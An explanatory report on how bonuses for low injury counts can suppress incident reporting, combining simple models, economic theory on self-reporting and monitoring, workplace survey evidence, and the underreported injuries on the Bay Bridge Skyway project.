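# How Rewards for Clean Safety Records Affect Incident Reporting, from Workplaces to AI Developers

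## How a reward for a clean record can change what is reported

A clean-record reward is any payment, discount or privilege that depends on having few or no recorded incidents. Employers give such rewards to workers and supervisors, insurers give them to customers who make no claims, and governments include them in payments to contractors and hospitals. The rewards are meant to encourage prevention, but people can also earn them by looking for incidents less or by not reporting the ones they find, which improves the record without reducing the danger. Anyone who paid AI developers for incident-free records would face the same problem.

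*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of an employer that pays each worker $100 for a year without a reported injury. A worker who cuts a hand in November and doesn't report it collects the same $100 as a worker who was never hurt. The employer cannot tell the two apart because it bases the payment on the injury log, which contains only injuries that somebody noticed and reported. Watching every worker all year would reveal the difference, but it would cost far more than $100 per worker. Safety specialists call this kind of scheme a rate-based program because it rewards a low number or rate of reported injuries. A behavior-based program rewards actions such as reporting hazards, whatever the injury count.

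A short identity describes what ends up in the log:

R = N × d × r

R is the number of recorded incidents, N is the number of real incidents, d is the share of real incidents that someone detects, and r is the share of detected incidents that someone reports. Detecting an incident means finding out that it happened, which must come before any decision to report it. An incident may be an injury, an infection, a leak or a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

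Suppose a plant has 100 real incidents in a year. Staff detect 60 percent of them and report half of what they detect, so the log contains 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 incidents. The plant then introduces a bonus for a low count. Supervisors walk the floor less often, so detection falls to 40 percent, and workers report only a quarter of what they detect. The log now contains 100 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 incidents, a drop of two thirds, although there are still 100 real incidents. The count would also have fallen to 10 if the plant had prevented two thirds of its incidents and detection and reporting had not changed. With the bonus in place, real incidents could even rise by half, to 150, and the log would contain 150 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 15, still only half the original count.

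A reward for a clean record can also penalize improvement. If the first plant installs better sensors and fixes some of the problems they reveal, real incidents might fall to 80 while detection rises to 90 percent. The plant would then record 80 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36 incidents and lose its bonus, even though it had become safer.

Epidemiologists estimate the total number of infections from an official count by working backward from the share that gets reported. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, distinguish infections in people who never see a doctor from infections that a doctor sees but that are not reported to the authorities. In their illustration, 90 percent of infections cause symptoms, 60 percent of people with symptoms seek care, and the notification system captures 55 percent of those. Multiplying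 these shares gives about 30 percent, so 1,000 reported cases represent roughly 3,400 infections.

In that illustration, most cases are missing from the count even though nobody earns a bonus for keeping it low. Workplace injuries also go unreported for reasons other than bonuses. *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of US workers and found that between 20 and 91 percent did not report their injuries or illnesses to management or to workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things, from needlestick injuries to low back pain. Workers gave reasons such as fear, the time reporting takes, not knowing how to report, and a belief that getting hurt is part of the job. Evidence against a bonus therefore has to show that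 the bonus reduced reporting further, since reporting can be low without one. Suppression is a fall in recorded incidents that comes from less reporting, with no fall in real incidents.

### The decision to hide

Consider a worker or a company that already knows of an incident. Reporting it means losing the bonus, B. Hiding it means keeping B unless there is independent discovery: the incident comes to light through someone other than the party rewarded for a clean record, such as a doctor, a customer or an inspector. Call the probability of that q, and suppose the party must then pay back k times B in all, the original bonus included. The expected gain from hiding is

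B − q × kB = B(1 − kq)

which is positive whenever q is below 1/k.

If someone caught hiding an incident only has to return the bonus, hiding pays unless discovery is certain, because the worst outcome is having no bonus, like a colleague who reported an incident. If the hider has to repay five times the bonus, hiding pays as long as fewer than one in five hidden incidents are discovered. With a $100 bonus, a fivefold repayment and a 5 percent chance of discovery, the expected gain from hiding is $75. The payer would have to demand twenty times the bonus to remove that gain.

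The condition does not depend on the size of the bonus, but it should if hiding an injury has any downside that does not grow with B, such as criminal penalties, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. An injured worker who says nothing may also have to forgo treatment or pay for it privately. When these downsides are fixed, a $10 voucher may have no effect on reporting while a large bonus has a substantial one. This fits the view of several experts GAO interviewed that workers are most likely to keep quiet when the injury is minor or easy to hide, which makes q low, and when the reward is relatively large.

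Peer pressure can also discourage reporting. If each member of a 20-person team gets a $100 bonus only when nobody reports an injury, a worker who reports a sprained wrist costs the other 19 a total of $1,900. GAO's experts thought the potential for underreporting was even greater under team bonuses like this. Colleagues can also press each other to work carefully, and the formula doesn't include that either.

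The largest omission is probably the value of learning from the incident. Morantz and Mas (2008), in *Does Post-Accident Drug Testing Reduce Injuries?*, a study of a large US retail chain, warn that unreported hazards may grow and cost the company more in the long run. Most of that loss falls on people who did not choose to stay silent, such as the next worker to use the machine or the employer who would have repaired it. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. GAO notes that the refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates, and that an independent panel later found workers there feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. Neither fact establishes that the bonuses contributed to the explosion, but a refinery benefits far more from learning about a risky condition than from having an accurate count of cut hands.

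*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives a general version of the hiding condition. In its model, people may commit a harmful act, and an authority examines only some of them. Anyone who reports their own act always pays a fixed penalty, while anyone who stays silent pays a larger penalty, but only if an examination catches them. People report when the fixed penalty is no greater than the larger one multiplied by q, the probability of examination. If the fixed penalty is the lost bonus B and the larger one is kB, people report when B ≤ q × kB, which means q must be at least 1/k.

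Kaplow and Shavell prove from this setup that for any enforcement scheme that relies on examinations alone, a scheme with self-reporting can deter exactly as much and cost less to run. Suppose an offender faces a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine, an expected cost of $100. The authority now offers a fine of $100, or slightly less, to anyone who confesses. Offending costs what it did before, so the same people offend, but they come forward, and the authority no longer has to spend money examining them. Kaplow and Shavell add that the reasoning extends to private arrangements, such as an employer's policy of being more lenient with workers who admit to pilfering than with those it catches.

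Compared with that scheme, a clean-record reward looks badly designed. It gives people more to lose by reporting an incident and does nothing by itself to increase the penalty for hiding one. It may also come with weaker checks. When Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to acts of differing harmfulness, the best policy is to examine most often the people who report having done nothing, and never to examine those who confess to the worst acts. By contrast, the Voluntary Protection Programs of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, exempted employers with exemplary safety systems and relatively low injury rates from routine inspections, as GAO described them in 2012. There are sensible reasons to inspect good employers less, but when they are judged good partly because they report few injuries, fewer inspections also mean a lower q. Aviation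 regulators change the other side of the inequality. They offer limited immunity, a promise not to penalize someone who reports, with stated exceptions, so people have less to lose by reporting.

The proof assumes that people know what they did. Kaplow and Shavell concede that some will not, and give the example of a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. They treat this ignorance as one of several reasons why people might fail to report. Where clean records are rewarded, people can also deliberately avoid finding out what they did, so that they have nothing to report.

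### Looking less

A company that has not searched for incidents can truthfully sign a statement that it knows of none. Because it has concealed nothing, a penalty for concealment would not apply to it, however large.

Heavier penalties for concealment can make ignorance more attractive. In the earlier example, the bonus is $100 and the chance of discovery is 5 percent. A company that doesn't know about an incident loses only the bonus if an outsider finds it, so ignorance costs $5 on average. If a company caught hiding an incident must repay five times the bonus, hiding costs $25 on average, so a company that finds an incident will hide it rather than report it and lose $100. If the repayment is twenty times the bonus, hiding costs $100 on average, the same as reporting. The larger repayment removes the profit from hiding, but it also raises the advantage of never finding out from $20 to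 $95.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analyzed this problem for companies whose employees commit crimes. US law traditionally made a company liable for such crimes whether or not it had tried to prevent them, a rule called strict liability. Under that rule, monitoring employees reduces the fines a company expects to pay by deterring some crimes, but increases them by exposing more of the crimes that still occur. Arlen proved that if the increase outweighs the reduction, no fine will induce the company to monitor, because a bigger fine only makes each discovery more expensive.

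Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, restate the argument with numbers. Without monitoring, five employees commit a wrong and the authorities have a 1 in 5 chance of detecting each one, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees commit a wrong, but the chance of detection rises to 1 in 2, so the company expects to pay 1.5 fines plus the cost of monitoring. The company is therefore better off not monitoring, whatever the size of the fine. Monitoring reduces real incidents by 40 percent but raises the expected number of recorded incidents by half.

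A bonus that shrinks by a fixed amount with each recorded incident works exactly like that fine. An all-or-nothing bonus also favors the company that does not monitor, even though it is less safe. If each of its five wrongs has an independent one-in-five chance of detection, it has a clean record in a given year with probability (4/5)^5, or about 33 percent. The company that monitors commits three wrongs, each with an independent one-in-two chance of detection, so its probability of a clean record is (1/2)^3, or 12.5 percent.

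The result depends on two conditions. The first is that what a company learns about itself may reach the authorities. Arlen and Kraakman think this likely, since prosecutors can subpoena a company's records and employees may talk. For example, a securities firm that tapes its brokers' calls deters some fraud but also creates evidence against itself. The second condition is that monitoring does not prevent too many wrongs. In another of their examples, monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to two, each of the remaining two has a 1/3 chance of being detected, and the company's expected fines fall from F to two thirds of F. The company has some reason to monitor, but it saves only a third of a fine by preventing three wrongs, so it will probably monitor less than it should.

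Their remedy is to make liability depend partly on whether the company monitored. Suppose the fine is twice the cost of proper monitoring and falls only on companies that failed to monitor. Not monitoring then costs twice as much as monitoring, so the company monitors. This works only if courts can recognize proper monitoring. It also means that a company that escapes all liability by monitoring no longer pays for the harm its business does. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favor making companies that monitor and report pay much less, but still something. *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, a later discussion of the same trade-off, treats how much less they should pay as an open question.

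Rewards could also be used this way, by paying companies to search for and report problems. Arlen and Kraakman accept that in theory payments can achieve much of what penalties do, but they argue against paying companies. They object that the state would have to pay every firm, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and that a firm paid for reporting its employees' misconduct might encourage misconduct in order to report it. The latter objection seems weaker for accidents than for fraud, since few employers would want an explosion even if they were paid to report it, but they could easily produce large numbers of trivial hazard reports.

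Looking less for incidents matters most where harm is hard to see. A worker's broken leg is obvious without a detection program, but an infection, a slow leak or a near miss on an empty factory floor may go unnoticed unless someone looks for it.

### Telling suppression from improvement

Nobody observes N, so researchers have to infer how it changed. One method, the severity test, compares the fall in minor incidents, which are easy to hide, with the fall in severe ones, which are not. Suppose a site records 90 minor injuries and 10 severe ones in the year before a bonus is introduced. If it records 30 minor and 3 severe the next year, prevention is a plausible explanation. If it records 30 minor and 10 severe, either the site has become much better at preventing only the injuries that are easy to hide, or workers have stopped reporting many of them.

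The test assumes that people report severe injuries more reliably, and there is good evidence that they do. Kyung and colleagues reviewed a 2003 study by Biddle, which followed Michigan workers whose doctors had identified work-related pain from repetitive strain. Of all these workers, 68 percent had filed no claim for workers' compensation. The figure fell to 45 percent among those who had lost work time, but even among those who had missed more than seven days in a row, it was still 27 percent.

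A drug test that follows a reported accident gives workers a reason not to report, much as losing a bonus does. An employee assistance program, which offers counseling, gives them no such reason. *Employee assistance programs, drug testing, and workplace injury* examined both kinds of anti-drug program at 1,405 US establishments in 1988. Establishments with drug testing had fewer minor injuries, which caused no lost work time, but their rate of lost-work injuries showed no significant difference. Establishments with assistance programs had fewer of both. Underreporting would produce this contrast, but the study compared different workplaces and did not track changes within each one, so other differences between them may account for part of it.

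A suspicious pattern can also have an innocent cause. New gloves, for example, prevent cuts but not falls from scaffolding. Severe injuries are rare enough that a change from 10 to 7 at one site may be luck. Official records also miss some deaths. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a comparison of Norwegian registers, cites an Australian study that used coroners' records from 1989 to 1992 and found that a third of deaths from work injuries appeared in neither the safety authorities' records nor those of the compensation agencies.

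Better evidence comes from records that the rewarded party does not control. In *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021) matched Sweden's national injury register against a labor market insurance company's files. They used capture–recapture, which estimates how many cases are missing from both lists based on how much the lists overlap. Suppose one list has 600 injuries, the other has 400, and 200 appear on both. The second list includes a third of the injuries on the first. If it includes a third of all injuries, the true total is 1,200. The two lists together contain only 800, so another 400 are missing from both. The estimate requires the lists to be independent, but a worker protecting a bonus may well stay off both, which makes the overlap misleadingly large and the estimate too low.

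Medical records offer a more direct comparison, but researchers seldom get access to them. GAO's experts gave this as one reason the effect of safety bonuses is hard to measure. Regulators can get access, and in 2009 OSHA began auditing the logs in which US employers must record work injuries above a certain severity ("recordable" injuries). It planned to cover about 350 worksites over two years. Inspectors compared the logs with workers' medical records and interviewed workers, managers and first-aid providers. GAO pointed out that OSHA had not chosen a nationally representative sample, so the audits could not show how much safety bonuses affected reporting across the country.

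An audit of this kind measures r for incidents serious enough to have sent someone to a doctor. It reveals little about d, because an incident that nobody noticed leaves no medical file. To estimate d, someone has to search for unnoticed incidents, as epidemiologists do when they survey households about recent illness and ask for stool samples. Gibbons and colleagues describe several such studies. Most of these methods don't work for near misses, which leave no patient or insurance claim to compare with the log.

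The last method uses timing. Workers can stop reporting injuries on the day a bonus begins, whereas training and new equipment usually take months to reduce injuries. When the bonus ends, the machine guards stay in place, but workers no longer lose money by reporting injuries. A sudden jump in reported minor injuries after the last payment therefore suggests that the earlier fall was partly due to underreporting. Workers may also become less careful without the bonus, so timing works best in combination with the severity test or an outside record.

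The effect of a policy is easier to measure when the policy starts in some places and not in others. The retail chain that Morantz and Mas studied already used other forms of drug testing when it began to test employees who reported an accident. Workers could avoid the new test by having fewer accidents or by reporting fewer of them. Injury claims fell significantly in the districts that adopted the test, and fell most among full-time, male and longer-serving employees. Morantz and Mas concluded that such programs can reduce claims, but they also found "circumstantial evidence" that part of the fall came from employees being less willing to report.

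## What surveys show about bonuses for low injury rates

Rate-based programs are fairly common in US factories. In 2010 GAO surveyed a nationally representative sample of manufacturers with 11 or more workers. It estimated from 663 replies that 22 percent had a rate-based program and 14 percent had a behavior-based one. Among manufacturers with at least 250 workers, 45 percent had a rate-based program. Nearly three quarters of all manufacturers with rate-based programs rewarded workers for having no reported injuries at all, so a single report could mean losing the whole reward. More than half gave meals, and more than half gave money. Individual frontline workers could earn the reward at 43 percent of these manufacturers, and supervisors could at 20 percent.

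Employers rarely reward low injury rates without also using other safety programs or policies, so any effect of the rewards on reporting is hard to isolate. GAO estimated that 69 percent of manufacturers disciplined workers for unsafe practices and 56 percent required drug or alcohol tests after an incident. Only 0.3 percent rewarded low injury rates and had none of the other programs or policies in the survey. Workers who hide injuries at a factory with a bonus may be trying to keep the bonus or to avoid discipline or a drug test.

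Employers may adopt the programs partly to avoid losing contracts, since companies sometimes ask a manufacturer for its injury rate before they sign. Among contract manufacturers whose clients had asked, 38 percent had rate-based programs, compared with 13 percent of those whose clients had not. These estimates are rough, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 24 to 55 percent and 7 to 23 percent. Company size may also explain some of the difference, because large manufacturers are more likely to have the programs and clients may ask them for injury rates more often.

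GAO also looked for research on whether the programs suppress reports, and found very little. It searched more than 600 abstracts and kept 26 sound US studies of workplace safety from 2001 to 2011. Six of these evaluated incentive programs, and two tested the effect on reporting. Neither found an effect, but only one, a 2005 survey of nurses in two states by Brown and colleagues, looked at rate-based programs. The other, Lauver and Lester's 2007 study, looked at behavior-based programs, which give workers much less reason to hide an injury. Both relied on workers' perceptions of reporting, which GAO warned may differ from what workers actually report.

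Another of the six, by Hinze (2002), compared how the two kinds of program affected injury rates. Rates fell with behavior-based rewards but not with rate-based ones. This result doesn't fit either side of the argument well, because rate-based bonuses should lower the recorded rate whether they prevent many injuries or stop many workers from reporting them. Employers with high injury rates may be the ones that introduce bonuses, which could mask either effect.

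The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, and several expected programs that reward low injury rates to discourage reporting, especially when injuries were minor or rewards went to teams. This effect was plausible, but nobody had measured it well. GAO interpreted the research as showing that an employer's general approach to safety influences reporting more than any single program does. It thought a program based on injury rates might have no effect on reporting in a workplace with a good safety culture.

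### Prizes and punishment among carpenters

For *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters at union training schools in Chicago, St. Louis and southern Illinois. Of those approached, 85 percent took part. In an anonymous questionnaire filled in during class, they said which of eight safety practices their current site used and how often workers there reported their injuries. Forty-seven percent said injuries were reported always or most of the time, and 31 percent said rarely or never.

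Lipscomb and colleagues compared sites using prevalence ratios. A ratio of 1.23 for individual rewards means that apprentices on sites with such rewards were 1.23 times as likely as other apprentices to say that workers usually reported injuries. The table gives the ratios for rewards and discipline, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Practice on the current site | Apprentices working under it | Says that workers usually report injuries | Feels able to report without worrying about the job |
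|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for individuals | 140 | 1.23 (1.04–1.46) | 0.99 (0.87–1.14) |
| Rewards for groups | 85 | 1.26 (1.03–1.53) | 0.94 (0.79–1.13) |
| Rewards for supervisors | 59 | 1.00 (0.75–1.33) | 0.91 (0.73–1.14) |
| Discipline for injury | 71 | 0.51 (0.34–0.78) | 0.46 (0.32–0.66) |

In this study, which writers on safety bonuses often cite, low reporting was associated with punishment but not with prizes. On sites that disciplined injured workers, 24 percent of apprentices said that workers usually reported injuries, compared with 48 percent elsewhere. On sites that offered individuals cash or prizes for having no injury, the figure was 56 percent, compared with 45 percent elsewhere. Few apprentices worked under supervisor rewards, so that ratio is imprecise and is consistent with anything from a quarter less reporting to a third more.

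Some apprentices did connect prizes with hiding injuries. Of the 150 who knew of coworkers using private health insurance for a work injury, 55 (37 percent) said one reason was that a workers' compensation claim could lead to discipline or lost prizes. The questionnaire combined discipline and prizes in one answer, so the number who had prizes in mind is unknown. A larger group, 64 percent, said employers look unfavorably on workers who file claims or may lay them off.

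The apprentices' written comments about prizes were mixed. One thought that prizes for not getting hurt were the only thing that worked, because people then tried harder to be safe. Another described crews hiding injuries: "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." Another comment fits GAO's finding about clients. The apprentice who wrote it had worked for a company that needed a zero-accident record to keep its contract with a major customer, and had understood that anyone who got hurt would lose their job.

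The survey was cross-sectional, recording each site's practices and reporting at a single time, so it cannot show what reporting was like before the prizes began or what it would have been without them. Well-run sites may be more likely both to give prizes and to welcome reports. Suppose that without prizes, 65 percent of workers on well-run sites and 25 percent on badly run ones say that people usually report injuries, and that prizes lower both figures by 10 percentage points. If 90 percent of the workers with prizes are on well-run sites, 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 15 = 51 percent of them will say that people usually report injuries. If the workers without prizes are split equally between the two kinds of site, the figure for them is 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 25 = 45 percent. Prizes would then appear to improve reporting even though they had reduced it on every site that gave them.

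Something like this may have happened among the carpenters. Sites with prizes were also more likely to coach workers about unsafe behavior, and coaching had its own prevalence ratio of 1.22. Lipscomb and colleagues had too few apprentices in each combination to separate the effects of prizes and coaching. They warn that the lack of an association is not evidence that the programs have no effect. Apprentices could also judge only the injuries they had heard about, and most would not have heard about an injury that a coworker hid well.

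The result for discipline has the same weakness, since a foreman who punishes people for getting hurt probably discourages reports in other ways. But the association is much larger and appears in both columns of the table. On sites with such discipline, 30 percent of apprentices felt able to report an injury without worrying about their job, compared with 66 percent on other sites.

A follow-up survey casts doubt on the earlier finding that linked prizes with more reporting among union carpenters. *Non-reporting of work injuries and aspects of jobsite safety climate* (2015) covered 1,155 union carpenters in Washington State, nearly half of whom thought it best not to report minor injuries. Barnetson (2015), a Canadian labor researcher, writes in a summary of the results that failure to report rose when workers were offered cash or prizes for low injury numbers. It almost doubled when they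 faced discipline, which the earlier survey had also linked with much less reporting. Barnetson also quotes a carpenter who knew of a colleague with a broken wrist. To protect the foreman's safety bonus, the colleague said he had broken it at home.

Prizes and discipline may differ mainly in how much a worker loses by reporting an injury. A worker might lose a free lunch or a gift card under a prize program, but months of pay through discipline. If so, a large enough bonus would suppress reports much as discipline does, and a survey of sites with small prizes would miss the effect. Nobody seems to have tested this. In his reply to GAO, David Michaels, then the head of OSHA, objected to raffles and pizza parties for injury-free periods, but thought it even worse to threaten injured workers with drug tests, discipline or dismissal.

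A supervisor's bonus can also make workers afraid to report injuries, because a foreman who loses money when someone reports one often has a say in who works on the next job. The carpenter with the broken wrist was protecting someone else's bonus, so a survey covering only workers' own prizes would not count him.

### Recorded and actual injuries

A few researchers have compared official records with other evidence of injury, which is more reliable than asking people how often their colleagues report. Pransky, Snyder and colleagues surveyed workers and managers at three industrial facilities with safety incentives for *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999). Fewer than 5 percent of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, yet more than 85 percent had experienced work-related symptoms. Many of those symptoms were presumably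 aches that don't belong in an injury log, but 30 percent of the workers had lost work time or worked under restrictions because of their ailment, which normally makes an injury recordable. By that measure, at most about one in six workers with a recordable problem had officially reported one.

Bonuses were not prominent among the workers' reasons for not reporting injuries. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) summarizes those reasons: 27 percent thought their symptoms were not serious enough to take to the plant nurse, 25 percent saw pain as an inevitable part of the job, and 10 percent feared discipline. The incentives seem to have worked more through managers, who were aiming for no reported injuries and misunderstood which injuries they had to record. Pransky and colleagues judged the influence of the incentives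 on reporting to be "indirect, but significant." They had no similar facilities without incentives for comparison, and said they would need either that or data from before and after a program began to establish how far the programs were responsible.

Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, used a better outside record, the insurance files for 37 companies building a large semiconductor factory. The project's owner ran an insurance program covering the contractors, so the researchers could compare each company's official injury log with those files. Park and Yoon (2021), in *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, report that the results depended heavily on safety climate, which is roughly how seriously workers think their employer takes safety. Companies with a poor climate had failed to report 81 percent of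 eligible injuries, compared with 47 percent for companies with a good climate.

If two of these companies each had 100 eligible injuries, the well-run company's log would contain 53 of them and the badly run company's only 19. A client who awarded contracts or bonuses based on the logs would choose the badly run one.

That is a strong reason to distrust the logs, but Probst and her colleagues tested safety climate, not bonuses. They also measured a later step than the worker's decision to report. The injuries missing from the logs had reached the insurer, so someone had reported them, and the employer had then left them out. If a worker hides an injury to protect a prize and never files a claim, the injury appears in neither the employer's logs nor the insurer's records.

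According to GAO, OSHA inspectors had visited 264 worksites by October 2011 to audit their injury logs, and almost half had errors that would have changed the injury rate OSHA uses to choose sites for inspection. Three quarters of the sites had an incentive program, a disciplinary policy or post-injury drug testing. GAO gives only one figure for all three, so we can't draw conclusions from it about bonuses in particular. The most common errors were fairly minor, such as recording the wrong number of days off work.

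The gap between injuries and reports can be large even where workers have no bonus to protect. Park and Yoon surveyed employees at a South Korean semiconductor company that had received no reports of work-related musculoskeletal disorders since 2016. Of the 2,862 who replied in October 2017, 55 percent had felt pain or discomfort in the past year, although many thought that work had contributed little to it. In explaining why they had not told the company, 305 people said they had not wanted to make it a big deal for their department and supervisors, and 112 said they had not wanted to burden coworkers. Only 12 percent of the employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so the survey may overstate how common symptoms were. Still, the answers suggest that loyalty to a team can keep people from reporting even without a team bonus.

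Moore and colleagues asked workers about incentives directly, in a questionnaire mailed to 614 members of a construction union in the US Northwest. They received 135 replies, mostly from plumbers and pipefitters. Thirty-six respondents had at some time failed to report an injury, and they ticked their reasons on a list of 21. Twenty-six said the injury was small, nine feared that contractors would not hire them again, and five wanted to get a safety incentive. One worried that coworkers would lose their incentives. This gives little support to the idea that team rewards stop people from reporting injuries, though workers may not like to admit to that kind of pressure.

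Five out of 36 is 14 percent, but some of the 36 may never have had a prize to lose. In the 2013 survey of apprentices, 32 percent had at some point worked for an employer that offered individuals cash or prizes for having no injury. If the same share applied here, only about 12 of the 36 would have had a prize to lose, and five of those 12 would have kept quiet to protect it. These numbers are far too small to rely on, but they illustrate how a low percentage in a survey of reasons for not reporting can hide a substantial effect on the workers who had a prize to lose.

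Kyung and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of underreporting, 18 of them cross-sectional, and found only one that tested incentives statistically, the 2013 survey of apprentices. Based on that survey, they list safety incentives among the factors associated with more reporting, but rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Their review does not include the Washington survey, whose results suggested the opposite. In all 12 studies that asked workers why they had not reported, some cited fear, usually of losing a job or a promotion, or of seeming careless or a complainer.

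*Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, published in October 2026, found that underreporting was 30 percent more common among nurses without permanent jobs and less common where the safety climate was better. This fits the carpenters' fears about their jobs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a bonus, and studies that do still seem to be missing.

### The case for the programs

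Some evidence suggests that safety bonuses change how people work. *Evaluating the effects of safety incentives on worker safety behavior control*, a 2024 study, cites several earlier studies in which financial rewards improved safe behavior more than other rewards did, although the effect faded with time. The study itself judges workers' behavior from images instead of counting injuries. This avoids the reporting problem, because it is harder to fake wearing a harness in a photograph than to leave a sprained wrist out of the injury log.

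Lipscomb and colleagues also describe a university building project in Colorado that rewarded both workers and supervisors for having few injuries. The project also penalized people for failing to report and removed hazards where possible. It recorded many minor injuries and very few serious ones, the opposite of what the severity test would predict if workers were hiding injuries. One well-managed project cannot show what bonuses do elsewhere, but it does show that rewards for low injury numbers can coexist with frequent reporting.

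The details of a reward probably also affect reporting. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes a bonus that Gregersen tested on groups of company drivers in Sweden. Each group began the year with 200 kronor per vehicle, to spend on a party or a trip, and lost 100 or 200 kronor for each accident a member caused. For a group with 30 cars, one accident cost at most about 3 percent of the fund, so members had less to gain by hiding it than they would under an all-or-nothing prize. Damage to a company car is also harder to hide than an injury such as a sore back.

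No one has shown that ordinary prizes for low injury rates, such as a meal or a gift card, suppress many reports. Some workers hide injuries to keep a prize or protect a foreman's bonus, but the surveys don't show how many, and their results conflict on whether reporting is lower where employers offer prizes. The evidence that these prizes prevent injuries is also weak. An employer deciding what to change first has more reason to stop punishing workers who get hurt than to end the prizes.

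*Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* reports a field experiment with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms in which encouraging managers and workers to cooperate on safety reduced both the rate and the severity of accidents. Researchers could test injury-rate bonuses much better with an experiment on that scale, by assigning the bonuses to some firms at random and checking the firms' injury logs against medical records.

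## Unrecorded injuries on the Bay Bridge and at Tennessee Valley Authority plants

Investigators in two American construction cases compared a contractor's injury log with medical files, insurance claims and injured workers' accounts. Bonuses on both projects depended on low injury numbers, and both logs omitted injuries. The investigators could trace particular injuries from the accident to the log, whereas surveys rely on workers' reports of how often injuries go unrecorded.

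One of the projects was the Skyway, a long section of the new eastern span of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. California decided to replace the old span after a 1989 earthquake. In January 2002 its transportation department, Caltrans, hired KFM, a joint venture of Kiewit, FCI and Manson, to build the Skyway for about $1.7 billion. KFM's crews drove piles deep into the floor of the bay, welded them into metal boxes and hoisted precast deck sections on top.

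### Bonuses on the Skyway

KFM paid crews bonuses for finishing work quickly, but a single recordable injury canceled the whole crew's bonus. The California State Auditor's *San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge Worker Safety* (2006) describes a plan that offered each welder $200 to $600 for completing one of the 28 foundation boxes, and the foreman twice as much. *Cooking The Books* (2006), a series on labor advocate Jordan Barab's blog Confined Space, describes a crew as a foreman and seven others. At the top rate, a welder whose injury was recorded lost $600 and cost the rest of the crew $4,800.

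Other plans paid more. An 11-person crew that placed concrete could share up to $37,560, but a recordable injury made the crew ineligible for at least two award periods. Foremen and managers received rewards of $100 to $3,000 for every 5,000 to 100,000 hours their crews worked without a recordable injury, along with "merit cards" that counted toward raises.

The penalty also grew with the severity of the injury. Under KFM's 2004 safety plan, one crew lost its reward after an ordinary recordable injury, but everyone on the job lost theirs if an injury led to time off work or restricted duties. KFM's workers and managers therefore had the most to gain by hiding serious injuries or making them look minor. This is a problem for the severity test, which depends on people reporting severe injuries more reliably than minor ones.

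One foreman with an injured knee told Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, that for months his coworkers carried him onto the boat to the work barges, where he did paperwork, so that KFM would have no lost days to record. Confined Space's *Cooking the Books, Part II* (2006) quotes a welder who said that after a colleague was struck on the head and insisted on seeing a doctor, a foreman pointed the injured man out to more than 30 workers on a boat as "the guy who lost you the incentive."

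Confined Space (2005) quotes an Oakland Tribune report that KFM also suspended without pay at least three of the eight workers with recorded injuries in 2004. KFM suspended a whole 16-member crew for a day after one of them slipped and cut his ear on a ladder. In the auditor's survey of current and former workers, 52 of the 139 who replied had been injured on the project, and 24 of those had felt pressure not to report it. Fourteen workers said they had feared losing their jobs or some lesser retaliation, and five gave the incentives as a reason for not reporting injuries. The survey did not ask about incentives, so five is probably too low, but the order of the two reasons matches what the apprentice carpenters said about prizes and discipline.

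KFM's safety program also had good features. The company analyzed the hazards of each operation before work began, held daily safety talks, and rewarded workers who suggested improvements or whom safety staff saw working especially carefully. Forty-seven of the workers who answered the survey made positive comments about the program, and the auditor thought much of it was an example of best practice.

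### Fifteen more injuries

On paper, the Skyway was much safer than other large bridge projects in the Bay Area. In 2004 KFM recorded 1.47 injuries per 100 full-time workers, while the contractors on three of those other projects recorded 8.67. The auditor, who also had figures for a fourth project that finished in 2003, put KFM's rate for 2002 to 2004 at about a quarter of the average for the other projects.

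Cal/OSHA had unusually good access to the site through an informal partnership with KFM, which began in spring 2004 under an unsigned agreement. KFM let inspectors make extra visits, and they issued no citations for hazards that KFM promptly corrected. By October 2005 KFM had fixed about 200 hazards this way. Cal/OSHA argued that citations would have been slower, because an employer can leave a hazard in place during an appeal, which can take more than two years. The auditor worried that KFM now had less reason to fix hazards that inspectors had not found. Cal/OSHA also issued no citation after concluding in 2004 that KFM had exposed welders to excessive manganese fumes for about ten months without requiring respirators.

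The extra visits did little to reveal missing injuries, because the inspectors were there to look for hazards. Cal/OSHA's acting chief said that being on site so often made the logs less necessary. When the Tribune questioned KFM's injury rate in 2005, an inspector reviewed eight to ten cases in KFM's first-aid records and told the company that one of them belonged in the injury log. The agency did not follow up, and the injury was still missing from the log that KFM later gave the auditor.

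The auditor searched more thoroughly, surveying workers and comparing KFM's log with workers' compensation claims, medical records and the notes of Caltrans inspectors. The log listed 23 injuries by September 2005. The auditor found signs of 15 more injuries that might have been recordable, and signs of an illness among former welders who had worked in the fumes.

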